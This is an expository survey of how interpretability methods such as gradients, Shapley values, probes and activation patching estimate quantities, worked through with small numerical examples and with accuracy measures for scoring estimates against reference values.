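# Comparing interpretability methods that estimate the same quantity

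## What it means for two methods to estimate the same quantity

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to understand what trained models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but training produces a very large collection of numerical weights, and reading them one by one tells a person almost nothing. An interpretability method turns the model, or its behaviour, into something a person can inspect, such as a picture, a sentence or, very often, a number. The advantage of a number is that one can ask whether it is correct.

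### The numbers such methods return

Most of them are attribution scores, which express how much one part of the system matters to an output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort the methods by what receives the score:

- An input feature, such as a pixel or a word. In the occlusion method, researchers cover a patch of an image with a grey square and record how far the model's output moves.
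- An internal component, such as a neuron or a layer. Researchers switch it off, or overwrite its activity with activity from another run (activation patching), and again record the change.
- A training example. Researchers delete it, train the model again without it, and compare the two models.

Separate research communities developed these methods, but Zhang and colleagues found that they all use much the same techniques: perturbing something, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model.

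Other numbers, such as the error rate on new data, describe a model's average behaviour. Another example is partial dependence, which is the model's average output over a dataset when one input is fixed at a chosen value and the others vary as they do in the data. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) place error rates and attribution scores in the same mathematical class because each summarises a complicated function as a number or a short list of numbers.

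Methods that supposedly measure the same thing often return different numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that the methods rank the features identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. None of the methods can be judged right or wrong until someone specifies what the scores were supposed to equal.

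### Targets and estimates

Statisticians distinguish the quantity they want to know from the procedure they use to estimate it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) applies this distinction to interpretability. The *target quantity*, which the paper and statisticians call the "estimand", is the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. An *estimator* is a procedure that approximates the target quantity, and an *estimate* is the number it returns on one run. Researchers score estimates against a *reference value*, which is the exact value of the target quantity or a value precise enough to stand in for it.

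The question "How important is this word?" does not specify a quantity to estimate. Asking how far the model's score for "positive review" falls if a blank replaces the word nearly specifies one, but if the number is an average, one must also say what it is averaged over. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) requires every reported score to be written as an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions. One of Asiaee's examples concerns a simplified model that is supposed to match the original even when a tester swaps in internal values from another input. Swapping each value with probability 0.1 tests a mild claim, and raising the probability to 0.5 tests a much stronger one, even though the code and the name of the score stay the same.

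Human judgement is a poor replacement for a reference value. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, describes a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Evaluators tend to mark an explanation as correct when it highlights the animal, but if the classifier has learned to rely on the sofa, that explanation is wrong. Ghidini proposes defining the quantity first and calling an explanation wrong only when it is not close to that quantity's true value.

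When two methods disagree, either they share a target and at least one has estimated it badly, or they have different targets and both may be exactly right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states, "There is no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network." An estimate can still be wrong, because a network has many properties worth measuring and each has a right value.

### One function, three sets of scores

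Suppose a model with two inputs computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1 + 1 = 2, and we want to know how much each input matters there.

One answer is the *removal effect*, the change in output when a stated *substitute value* replaces one part. With a substitute value of 0, replacing x₁ gives f(0, 1) = 0, so the output falls by 2. Replacing x₂ gives f(1, 0) = 1, so it falls by 1. These effects add up to 3, more than the whole output of 2, because replacing either input makes the product x₁x₂ zero, so both effects include it.

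A faster method, *gradient times input*, multiplies each input by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that input. This product should roughly predict how far the output would fall if the input went to zero, because it is the slope times the distance to zero. The slope in x₁ is 2x₁ + x₂, which is 3 at (1, 1), and the slope in x₂ is x₁, which is 1. Both inputs equal 1, so the method returns (3, 1). It is faster because a single backward pass through a network yields the slopes for all the inputs at once, while removal needs a separate run for each input, and an image may have a million inputs.

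The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, is a part's removal effect averaged over all orders in which the parts could be added. At (0, 0), the output is 0. Adding x₁ first raises the output to 1, and adding x₂ then raises it to 2. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, since f(0, 1) = 0, and adding x₁ then raises the output by 2. The Shapley values are therefore (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for x₂. They add up to 2, with the product split evenly between the two inputs.

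If the target is the removal effect, the reference values are (2, 1). Gradient times input is exact for x₂ and too high by 1 for x₁. When x₁ drops from 1 by an amount d, the output falls by 3d − d², but the gradient captures only the 3d term. The error is small for a step of 0.1 (0.30 instead of 0.29), but removing x₁ is a step of 1, which makes the error 1. The function is linear in x₂, so this error doesn't occur there.

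Gradient times input can be much further off. Sarpong and Commey give the one-input function 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then flattens. At x = 1, gradient times input returns 0.034, while setting x to 0 changes the output by 0.993. With one input, the removal effect equals the Shapley value because there is only one order in which to add inputs, so the gap can't be explained as a different way of sharing the credit.

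The Shapley values in the two-input example also differ from (2, 1), by 0.5 on each input. The calculation was exact, so this difference is not an estimation error, and more computation would not reduce it. The Shapley values correctly measure a different quantity, which is each input's share of a total of 2 when the two inputs partly work together.

The gradient is also correct for anyone who wants the slope, which is exactly 3 at that point. A formula has no target until someone uses it for a purpose, and gradient times input is in error when it is used as a quick substitute for removing an input. Sometimes a method's derivation specifies the target. Zhang and colleagues explain that influence functions, which score training examples, approximate the effect of deleting an example and retraining, so the result of actual retraining is a fair standard for them. Many methods for scoring inputs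 are described only as measuring which inputs are "important". Bordt and colleagues point out that these methods give very different explanations of the same prediction, and conclude that they cannot all be making the same intuitive idea precise.

All three sets of scores rank x₁ above x₂, so comparing only the rankings would show perfect agreement. It would not reveal the gradient's error or the fact that the Shapley values estimate a different quantity.

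Changing the substitute value changes the target, even if the method keeps its name. In the example, using 0.5 instead of 0 changes the removal effects to (1.25, 0.5). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes each algorithm it surveys by two choices: how it removes a feature, which fixes the target, and how it approximates the resulting Shapley value, which introduces estimation error. The survey mentions a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. One version of the Shapley value replaces removed features with values that are plausible given the remaining features. It assigns body mass index high importance because the index correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which do influence the prediction. Another version draws replacements without regard to the remaining features and gives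 unused features a score of zero. The second version suits a programmer debugging the model, but an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features may well want the first.

The targets of two methods can differ in more than the choice of substitute. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for instance to predict whether the model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues stress that a probe's accuracy measures an association. High accuracy is not an estimate of how much more often the model would refuse if someone altered that activity, which is a different quantity.

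Sarpong and Commey propose a routine for researchers who find that two methods disagree. The researchers first check that both methods score the same output and the same units (pixels or regions, words or fragments of words). Next, they compare how each method defines an absent feature and what it substitutes for that feature. They then measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation, and report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ. By this standard, much of the disagreement in the literature is not evidence about the models, because studies often compare methods with different definitions.

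### Bias and variance

Running an estimator many times on the same problem would reveal two components of its error. *Bias* is the difference between the average estimate and the target quantity. *Variance* is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average, which measures how widely they scatter.

Gradient times input returns 3 for x₁ on every run. As an estimate of the removal effect, it has a bias of 1 and no variance, so averaging 100 runs doesn't reduce the error. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1.5, and a procedure can estimate it by picking one order at random. Each run returns 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it is always off by 0.5, but the estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.25. Averaging 100 random orders cuts the variance to 0.0025, which gives a typical error of 0.05.

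More computation therefore reduces variance but not bias. A gap that persists as the compute budget grows suggests that the method is biased or that it estimates a different quantity, and only the definitions can distinguish the two. For example, someone who compared the random-order procedure with the removal effect would find that its estimates converge to 1.5 instead of 2. They might report a bias of −0.5, even though the procedure estimates a different quantity by definition.

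Few practical methods avoid both bias and variance. Chen and colleagues list 24 algorithms for Shapley values and mark only three as free of both, each of which works for only one type of model. The algorithms that work on any model all have some variance as people usually run them. DeepLIFT, a fast method for neural networks, returns the same scores every time, but those scores are biased.

When the target is a property of the model, the model's errors are not errors of the estimator. For example, an estimator can perfectly recover the partial dependence of a badly fitted model, even though the model is wrong about the world. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) split the error in partial dependence estimates into bias and variance from the fitted model and bias and variance from the estimation. They simulated data from known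 formulas so they could compare each estimate with the true relation in the data. The variance from estimation is inversely proportional to the number of data points.

### Where reference values come from

The simplest source is direct calculation. The removal effects above took three evaluations of f, and for a real network they take one ordinary run plus one for each part removed. Exact Shapley values take much more computation because they require the output for every subset of the inputs, which is four subsets for two inputs and more than a million for twenty.

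When the target is an average over too many inputs to enumerate, researchers estimate it by sampling a large number of them. If x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a line of algebra shows that the average output of f is exactly 1. Averaging f over 30,000 random inputs would typically give a value within about 0.01 of that. For a large network, researchers use a sampled average like this to check methods that calculate the average from the weights.

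Checking the scores of training examples requires retraining the model with an example or group of examples left out. Each deletion takes a full training run, and since training usually involves randomness, the reference value varies somewhat between runs.

The remaining source is a planted answer, a fact that researchers build into a model or its data so that they know the correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers insert known shortcut words into the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether a method ranks those words near the top. A planted answer of this kind identifies which parts matter but not the size of their effect, and it is a valid reference only if the model uses what the researchers planted.

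## Theory: which methods share a target

Many methods have no stated target quantity, so Joshi and colleagues went through the main families of methods, inferred a target from each procedure, and compared it with the claim researchers usually make from the result.

### What each family estimates

| Methods | Usual claim | Quantity the procedure estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and local surrogates | These inputs are responsible for the output | How the output responds to changes around one input |
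| Shapley methods | These inputs are responsible for the output | Each input's average contribution relative to a chosen baseline |
| Probes | The model represents this concept | How well a simple classifier can predict the concept from the activations |
| Activation patching | This component is the mechanism | The change in output when stated activations replace the component's own |
| Sparse autoencoders | These are the model's basic concepts | The decomposition of activations that best trades accuracy against sparsity |

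A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, fit to the original model's outputs around one input. A baseline is the input, or set of inputs, that supplies the substitute values. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

No quantity in the right-hand column is enough to establish the claim beside it. For example, a probe can succeed by reading information that the model represents but never uses. Joshi and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues, who deleted the information that probes read and measured how much this harmed the model. They found no correlation between how easily a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on it.

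Many different sparse autoencoder dictionaries can fit the same data about equally well. If accurate reconstruction were the only goal, the features could be put through any reversible transformation, and the decoder could undo it without changing the error. Rewarding sparsity rules out many of these alternatives but doesn't guarantee that only one remains. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers the concepts that differ between them, up to order and scale, provided the concepts vary enough in the data. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the model uses the recovered concepts in its computation.

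The same team compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They graded both on a three-step scale: association, intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" count as mere convention. A typical example was a patching result reported as showing what a component "encodes". Language models did most of the grading and agreed only moderately on the wording. The percentages reflect how a reader might interpret the sentences and don't measure whether the experiments were sound.

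### Three choices and four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to write down what a method is after. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics found responses to photographs in a dead fish, and the paper's worry is that interpretability methods find explanations just as easily, even in networks with random weights. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model and defines the task by three choices:

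- The queries are questions with definite answers, together with a weighting that says how much each one matters. "What would the output be if this activation were 0?" is a query.
- The admissible explanations are the candidates, for example all linear probes, or all subgraphs of the network.
- The discrepancy measure says how bad a wrong answer is.

Writing μ for the weighting over queries and D for the discrepancy measure, the error of an explanation e is

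L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The target is the admissible explanation with the lowest L. A linear probe fits this scheme with observational queries, linear maps as candidates and classification error as D. A search for circuits, which are subgraphs that reproduce a behaviour, uses the output after everything outside the subgraph is removed. Two methods share a target when they use the same queries, candidates and D. If only the queries and D match, researchers can still score both methods on one scale, but their best explanations may differ.

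The paper then separates four failures that people tend to lump together as "fragility":

- *Estimation error*: the result moves with the random seed, the sample of data or the settings.
- *Misspecification*: even the best admissible explanation answers the queries badly, so the lowest L is still high.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest L.
- *Mismatch*: the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

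Only the first of these shrinks with more data and compute. Comparing an estimate with a reference value also doesn't reveal mismatch, because a perfect estimate of the wrong quantity gets a perfect score.

### Why an effect is identifiable and a location is not

A quantity is identifiable if the available observations and interventions determine it uniquely. The removal effect of a component is identifiable because the network is fully known, the researcher has chosen the substitute value and the inputs, and running the network with and without the change gives one number. There is no such procedure for finding "the place where the mechanism sits", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a small example.

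Let the input X be 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still copies X. A's removal effect is therefore exactly 0, and B's is too for the same reason. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0 even when X is 1. All three effects are correct and reproducible.

Now suppose a researcher looks for the circuit that produces the behaviour. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly, so three explanations tie with zero error. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no simplicity criterion that treats them alike can choose between them.

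Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the effect. It also explains how two sensible patching experiments can disagree about one component. Copying A's value from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 flips the output to 1, so A is sufficient. Removing A from a run with X = 1 leaves the output unchanged, so A is not necessary. The two experiments have different targets, so a paper that reports only one of them as "the importance of A" is incomplete.

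More queries can break the tie. If the researcher also asks what happens when A alone is set to 1 while X is 0, the real model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Asking the same question about B rules out the circuit containing only A, so the circuit containing both is the only one left. As long as some candidate matches the model exactly on every query, adding queries can remove explanations from the tied set but never add any.

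Real networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the redundant pathways. McGrath and colleagues found such redundancy in language models. When they removed a component that had looked important, other parts of the model compensated, which they called the "hydra effect". For methods that only predict, such as probes, ties come mainly from having too many flexible candidates, and the usual remedy is instead to restrict the candidates.

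### One name, several Shapley values

Shapley values are often seen as the principled choice because of a uniqueness theorem. In the theorem's standard form, only one rule for dividing credit gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing, hands out exactly the total, treats interchangeable players equally, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their credits from both. The theorem comes from game theory, where the game defines what every group of players would earn. A machine learning model doesn't define an output for "x₁ without x₂", so whoever applies Shapley values has to choose one. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that the attributions depend heavily on this choice.

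*Baseline Shapley* sets absent features to their values in one baseline input. *Random-baseline Shapley* averages those scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset. *Conditional Shapley*, the version that gave credit to body mass index even though the model didn't use it, averages the model's output over data points that match the input on the present features.

One example has two features, x and y, and a model that computes y² and ignores x. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. A single rare case has x = 5 and y = 5, and its output of 25 is 22.5 above the average. Conditional Shapley divides this difference between the features by fixing them one at a time and averaging the output over the matching data. Because the rare case is the only one with x = 5, fixing x first raises the average to 25, and x gets the whole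 22.5. The same holds for y when it is fixed first. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 11.25 even though the model ignores x, whereas Baseline Shapley gives x zero.

The theorem still holds, but its guarantee that an idle player gets nothing applies to the invented game, where x is far from idle, and not to the model.

With continuous data, conditional Shapley scores can be the same for every feature, whatever the model does. This happens when each of an input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, because fixing any one of them then singles out that input. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, of which it used three. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical.

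*Integrated gradients* extends the same theory to continuous inputs. For each feature, it averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the change in that feature. On the earlier function x₁² + x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, it returns (1.5, 0.5), the same as baseline Shapley. But on the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), it returns (180, 36), while baseline Shapley returns (170, 46). A researcher who tested only the first function would wrongly conclude that the two methods share a target.

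The two methods differ more on the minimum of two inputs. At (5, 1), again with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₂, the smaller input. Baseline Shapley gives each input 0.5, since the minimum stays at 0 unless both inputs are present. Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this case. Those numbers follow only if an absent input drops out of the minimum instead of taking its baseline value of 0, which contradicts their definition.

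Methods with different names sometimes share a target. Conditional and random-baseline Shapley coincide when the features are statistically independent, so whether two methods share a target can depend on the data as well as on the formulas.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a common form for eight attribution methods. Each one behaves as if it were fitting a linear model g to the original model f around an input x₀:

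g* = the linear g with the smallest average loss between f and g over random perturbations of x₀.

The methods differ in how they perturb the input and in what the linear model has to match.

| Method | Perturbation | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Add random noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Add noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
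| Gradient times input | Scale it by a number approaching 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Switch groups of features off, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switch groups of features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switch features one at a time | Outputs |

The proof for the gradient methods is to find the g that minimises the average squared difference between the slopes of f and g. The solution is the formula that the method already uses. Some well-known methods, including DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, do not fit the scheme.

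C-LIME and SmoothGrad estimate the same quantity. C-LIME fits a linear model to sampled outputs and SmoothGrad averages gradients, but Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two converge to the same scores. Any difference between them with a finite number of samples is therefore estimation error, so it makes sense to ask which method has less error.

Gradient times input and the plain gradient have different targets even when f is linear. For f = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ at the point (1, 100), the gradient is (2, 0.1) and gradient times input is (2, 10), so the two methods rank the features in opposite orders. Han and colleagues found the same difference in a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from national statistics. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, while integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

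They recommend the first group for continuous data because they hold that an explanation of a linear model should return that model. This is a choice of target. Someone who asks how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction wants the product, and a method that returns it is correct for that question.

Under their "no free lunch" theorem, no single explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. Suppose that every linear model has an error of at least d in approximating f at some input. For any explanation g*, we can then build a neighbourhood around such an input where g* has an error of at least d, however accurate it was in the neighbourhood where it was fitted. The proof allows this second neighbourhood to be anywhere, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails at inputs a user would care about.

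In an experiment by Han and colleagues, the choice of perturbation determined which explanation methods did best. They explained a neural network's predictions for 100 inputs, then perturbed the features each method had ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. Methods that switch features off or scale the input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise was added.

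### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, users cannot safely conclude from a positive score that raising the feature raises the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. Users often draw these conclusions. The paper gives the example of a clinical trial analysis that used Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria with no effect on survival.

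The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods, have both properties.

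There are also two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the small interval in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. A single training example outside the interval is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to continue any behaviour inside the interval with various straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

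An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a user cares about values between −1 and 1, the input is 0, and the baseline is −10. Inside that interval, model P computes x and model Q computes −x. Outside it, both are defined so that they equal −3 at the baseline. Completeness requires the score to be f(0) − f(−10), which is 0 − (−3) = 3 for both models, even though P increases with the feature on the interval and Q decreases. Changing the value at −10 to 5 would change both scores to −5 without changing either model on the interval. With more features, linearity allows the same construction on one feature while the others stay fixed.

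Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and must decide whether the model is rising or falling. Since P and Q have the same scores, the user's probability of being right about one equals the probability of being wrong about the other. The two chances of success therefore add up to 1, as they would with a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result, and training may seldom produce a model like Q. The paper partly addresses this objection with an average-case result for random polynomials and with experiments on eight datasets, in which these methods also failed to infer local behaviour. It recommends stating the question first, then querying the model many times while changing the feature and watching the output. The score of 3 is still the exact Shapley value, and the method fails because that quantity does not answer the user's question.

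*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the theorem as unsurprising, arguing that nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It reports failures for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features and proposes scoring features in groups. The criticism is a little unfair, since the polynomial result was already about simple models, but the grouping proposal is constructive.

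The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which has no baseline and would distinguish P from Q at once. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if learning it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs. A gradient fails this test if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because the function can turn in any direction just beyond the point. SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are sufficiently limited, and SHAP becomes informative once the user knows that the trees' depth is.

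The function x₁² + x₁x₂ has a curvature of 2 in x₁ everywhere, so if x₁ changes by d, the gradient's estimate of the effect is off by at most d². That bound is 0.01 for a step of 0.1 and 1 for complete removal of x₁ from (1, 1), which match the errors found earlier. A user who knows the curvature can therefore tell in advance when the gradient will be accurate enough to estimate the removal effect.

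### Whether "importance" is one concept

Bordt and colleagues concluded that attribution methods cannot all formalise one idea of importance. They describe two ways to argue that a formula captures an intuitive idea. One is a convergence argument, which shows that independent attempts to define the idea are equivalent. The classic case is computability, for which Turing's machines and two very different formalisms defined the same set of functions in the 1930s. Attribution methods have instead diverged as more were developed.

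The second way is to list properties that any acceptable definition must have and prove that only one quantity has them. Defenders of Shapley values argue this way, but Sundararajan and Najmi's examples show that the theorem determines how to divide credit among features only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

Other methods have different targets whatever baseline is chosen, so their answers can differ and both be correct, with neither approximating the other. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest groups of features that guarantee the prediction. For a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, while the minimal sufficient subsets are the first input alone and the second input alone.

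Han and colleagues would disagree with part of this diagnosis, because they argue that eight of the methods share a single goal, local approximation. But that goal does not specify the neighbourhood, and different neighbourhoods give different quantities to estimate, as the reversed ranking in the linear example showed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that if no concept of importance is privileged, researchers may choose a target on pragmatic grounds as long as they declare it. The right queries, candidates and error measure depend on the purpose, but once researchers have fixed them, which explanation is best is a fact about the model that they can get wrong. The paper acknowledges that nothing in its framework stops someone from choosing a task on which their favoured explanation will score best. Disclosure at least lets readers see that, for example, the list of candidates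 was short, and treat this as an assumption instead of a finding.

This position seems right, and Sundararajan and Najmi's example of a refused loan illustrates it. To advise the applicant, one can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age receives a score of zero and all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. This baseline gives exact reference Shapley values, and any estimator that uses the same baseline can fairly be scored against them. An auditor who saw the zero without the baseline might conclude that the model ignores age.

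## How estimates are scored against a reference value

Once someone has calculated reference values for a quantity that two methods estimate, researchers can score each method by how closely its estimates match those values. They usually want a single number, but the common ways of calculating one can disagree about which method is better. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. Many of these measures exist because researchers seldom know the correct explanation. When reference values are available, a few standard measures are enough, although each can mislead.

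### Two methods and four components

Suppose we remove each of four components separately, and the model's output falls by 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Two methods estimate these effects.

| Component | True effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method A doubles every effect. Method B is usually closer, but it puts components 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

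| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.325 | 0.15 | B |
| Mean squared error | 0.2025 | 0.035 | B |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.82 | A |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Overlap of the top two | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | A |

A researcher with time to study only two components should use A, because with B they would study component 3 instead of component 2. An engineer who wants to remove component 1 but keep the output above 1 should use B. If the output is now 2, removing the component lowers it to 1.2, whereas B predicts 1.3 and A predicts 0.4.

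Method A's estimates are also easy to correct. An exact measurement of component 1 shows that its estimate is twice the true value, and halving all the estimates makes them exact. This only works if the researcher has grounds to believe that the same factor applies to every component. Method B's errors don't share a common factor, so they can't be corrected this way.

For some uses, even the order of the estimates matters little. *WhatWorkedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run experiments, describes a system with two switches that works only when the first is on and the second is off. Suppose a prediction correctly gives 1 to the working setting and 0 to two others, but gives 0.9 instead of 0 to the setting with only the second switch on. The best setting still gets the highest score, but the predicted effects of flipping a switch are off by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5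 for always predicting no effect.

### The size of the error

The two usual measures of error are

mean absolute error = average over components of |estimate − reference value|

mean squared error = average over components of (estimate − reference value)².

Squaring gives large errors more weight. A third method that returned (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0) would be off by 0.6 on the first component and exact on the other three. Its mean absolute error would be 0.15, the same as B's, but its mean squared error would be 0.09, more than twice B's. Another option is the largest single error, which *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports for algorithms that compute the same Shapley values. This measure suits users who need every score to be accurate.

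An average error does not show which components the errors come from. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied attribution patching, which uses gradients from a single backward pass to estimate the effects that activation patching would measure one at a time. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so the average was much larger than the error on a typical component and much smaller than the error on those four.

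Errors also need to be compared with the size of the true effects. In the example, a method that returns 0 for every component has a mean absolute error of 0.325, the same as method A. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes how, when many people contribute data to a model, each person's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(I)/I, where I is the number of contributors. Since log(I)/I is about 0.046 for 100 contributors and 0.0009 for 10,000, an error of 0.001 is small with 100 contributors but about as large as the value itself with 10,000. Dividing the error by the average size of the true effects makes such cases comparable.

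### Correlation and overlap

Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of estimates against reference values follows a straight line. It doesn't change if all the estimates are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, so a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In one, the correlation was 0.946, and the paper concludes that attribution patching closely approximates the magnitude of the effects. That conclusion also needs an error measure, because Method A has a correlation of 1 even though it doubles every effect. In the other model, the correlation was only 0.089, which rules out a good match.

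Pearson correlation is also sensitive to extreme values. If the true effects are (10, 1, 2, 3) and the estimates are (10, 3, 2, 1), the correlation is 0.92 even though the last three estimates are in reverse order. The rank correlation is 0.2. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found a similar gap in a reward model, which scores other models' answers. Over 64 components, the Pearson correlation between two measures of importance was 0.42 and the rank correlation was 0.125. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme components.

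Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of components. Method B swaps two neighbours, so the sum is 2 and the result is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The formula gives a swap of neighbours the same weight anywhere in the list. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, of which ten have large effects and the rest have almost none. A method that orders the ten correctly and the other 990 at random gets a rank correlation of about 0.03, although it has found everything that matters.

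Overlap of the top k avoids this problem. It is the share of the k components with the largest true effects that a method also places in its own top k. It doesn't depend on the order within the top k or on the sizes of the estimates, but it does depend on k. Method B scores 1 of 1 at k = 1, 1 of 2 at k = 2 and 3 of 3 at k = 3, so someone who chooses k after seeing the results can make B look perfect.

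A method can improve on one measure without improving on another. Zhang and colleagues corrected attribution patching by measuring some components exactly and shifting the remaining estimates by the median error among the measured components. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time for exact measurements alone. Both procedures found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction did not help identify them.

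### Formulas for intervention effects

Barez and colleagues give versions of these measures for methods that score internal components. Let S be a component or a group of components, x an input, and M a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the model's preference for the correct answer. The measured effect of replacing the activations of S is

s(S, x) = M(model on x) − M(model on x with S replaced).

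If a method assigns S the score a(S, x), two formulas compare the scores with the measured effects:

intervention-effect agreement = correlation, over inputs x, between a(S, x) and s(S, x)

effect-size error = average, over inputs x, of |a(S, x) − s(S, x)|.

A Pearson or rank correlation can measure the agreement. The effect-size error is meaningful only if the scores are on the same scale as the effects. When they are not, the survey suggests normalised or rank-based measures.

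Both formulas hold the component fixed and vary the input, so they test whether a method identifies the inputs on which a component matters more. Many studies instead hold the input fixed and vary the component, which tests whether the method identifies the components that matter more. The results of these two tests can differ completely. For example, a method that gave every component its correct average effect, regardless of the input, might rank the components well on every input. But its score for any one component would never vary, so it would have no agreement over inputs.

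Nadaf calculated each correlation between two measures of importance over the 64 components of one pair of answers. One correlation was −0.445, with a p-value of 0.0002. Nadaf acknowledges that this p-value concerns the relation among components for that pair and isn't evidence that other pairs would give the same result. A low correlation also doesn't show that either measure is inaccurate, because they have different targets. One adds up what each component contributes to the score, while the other replaces the component.

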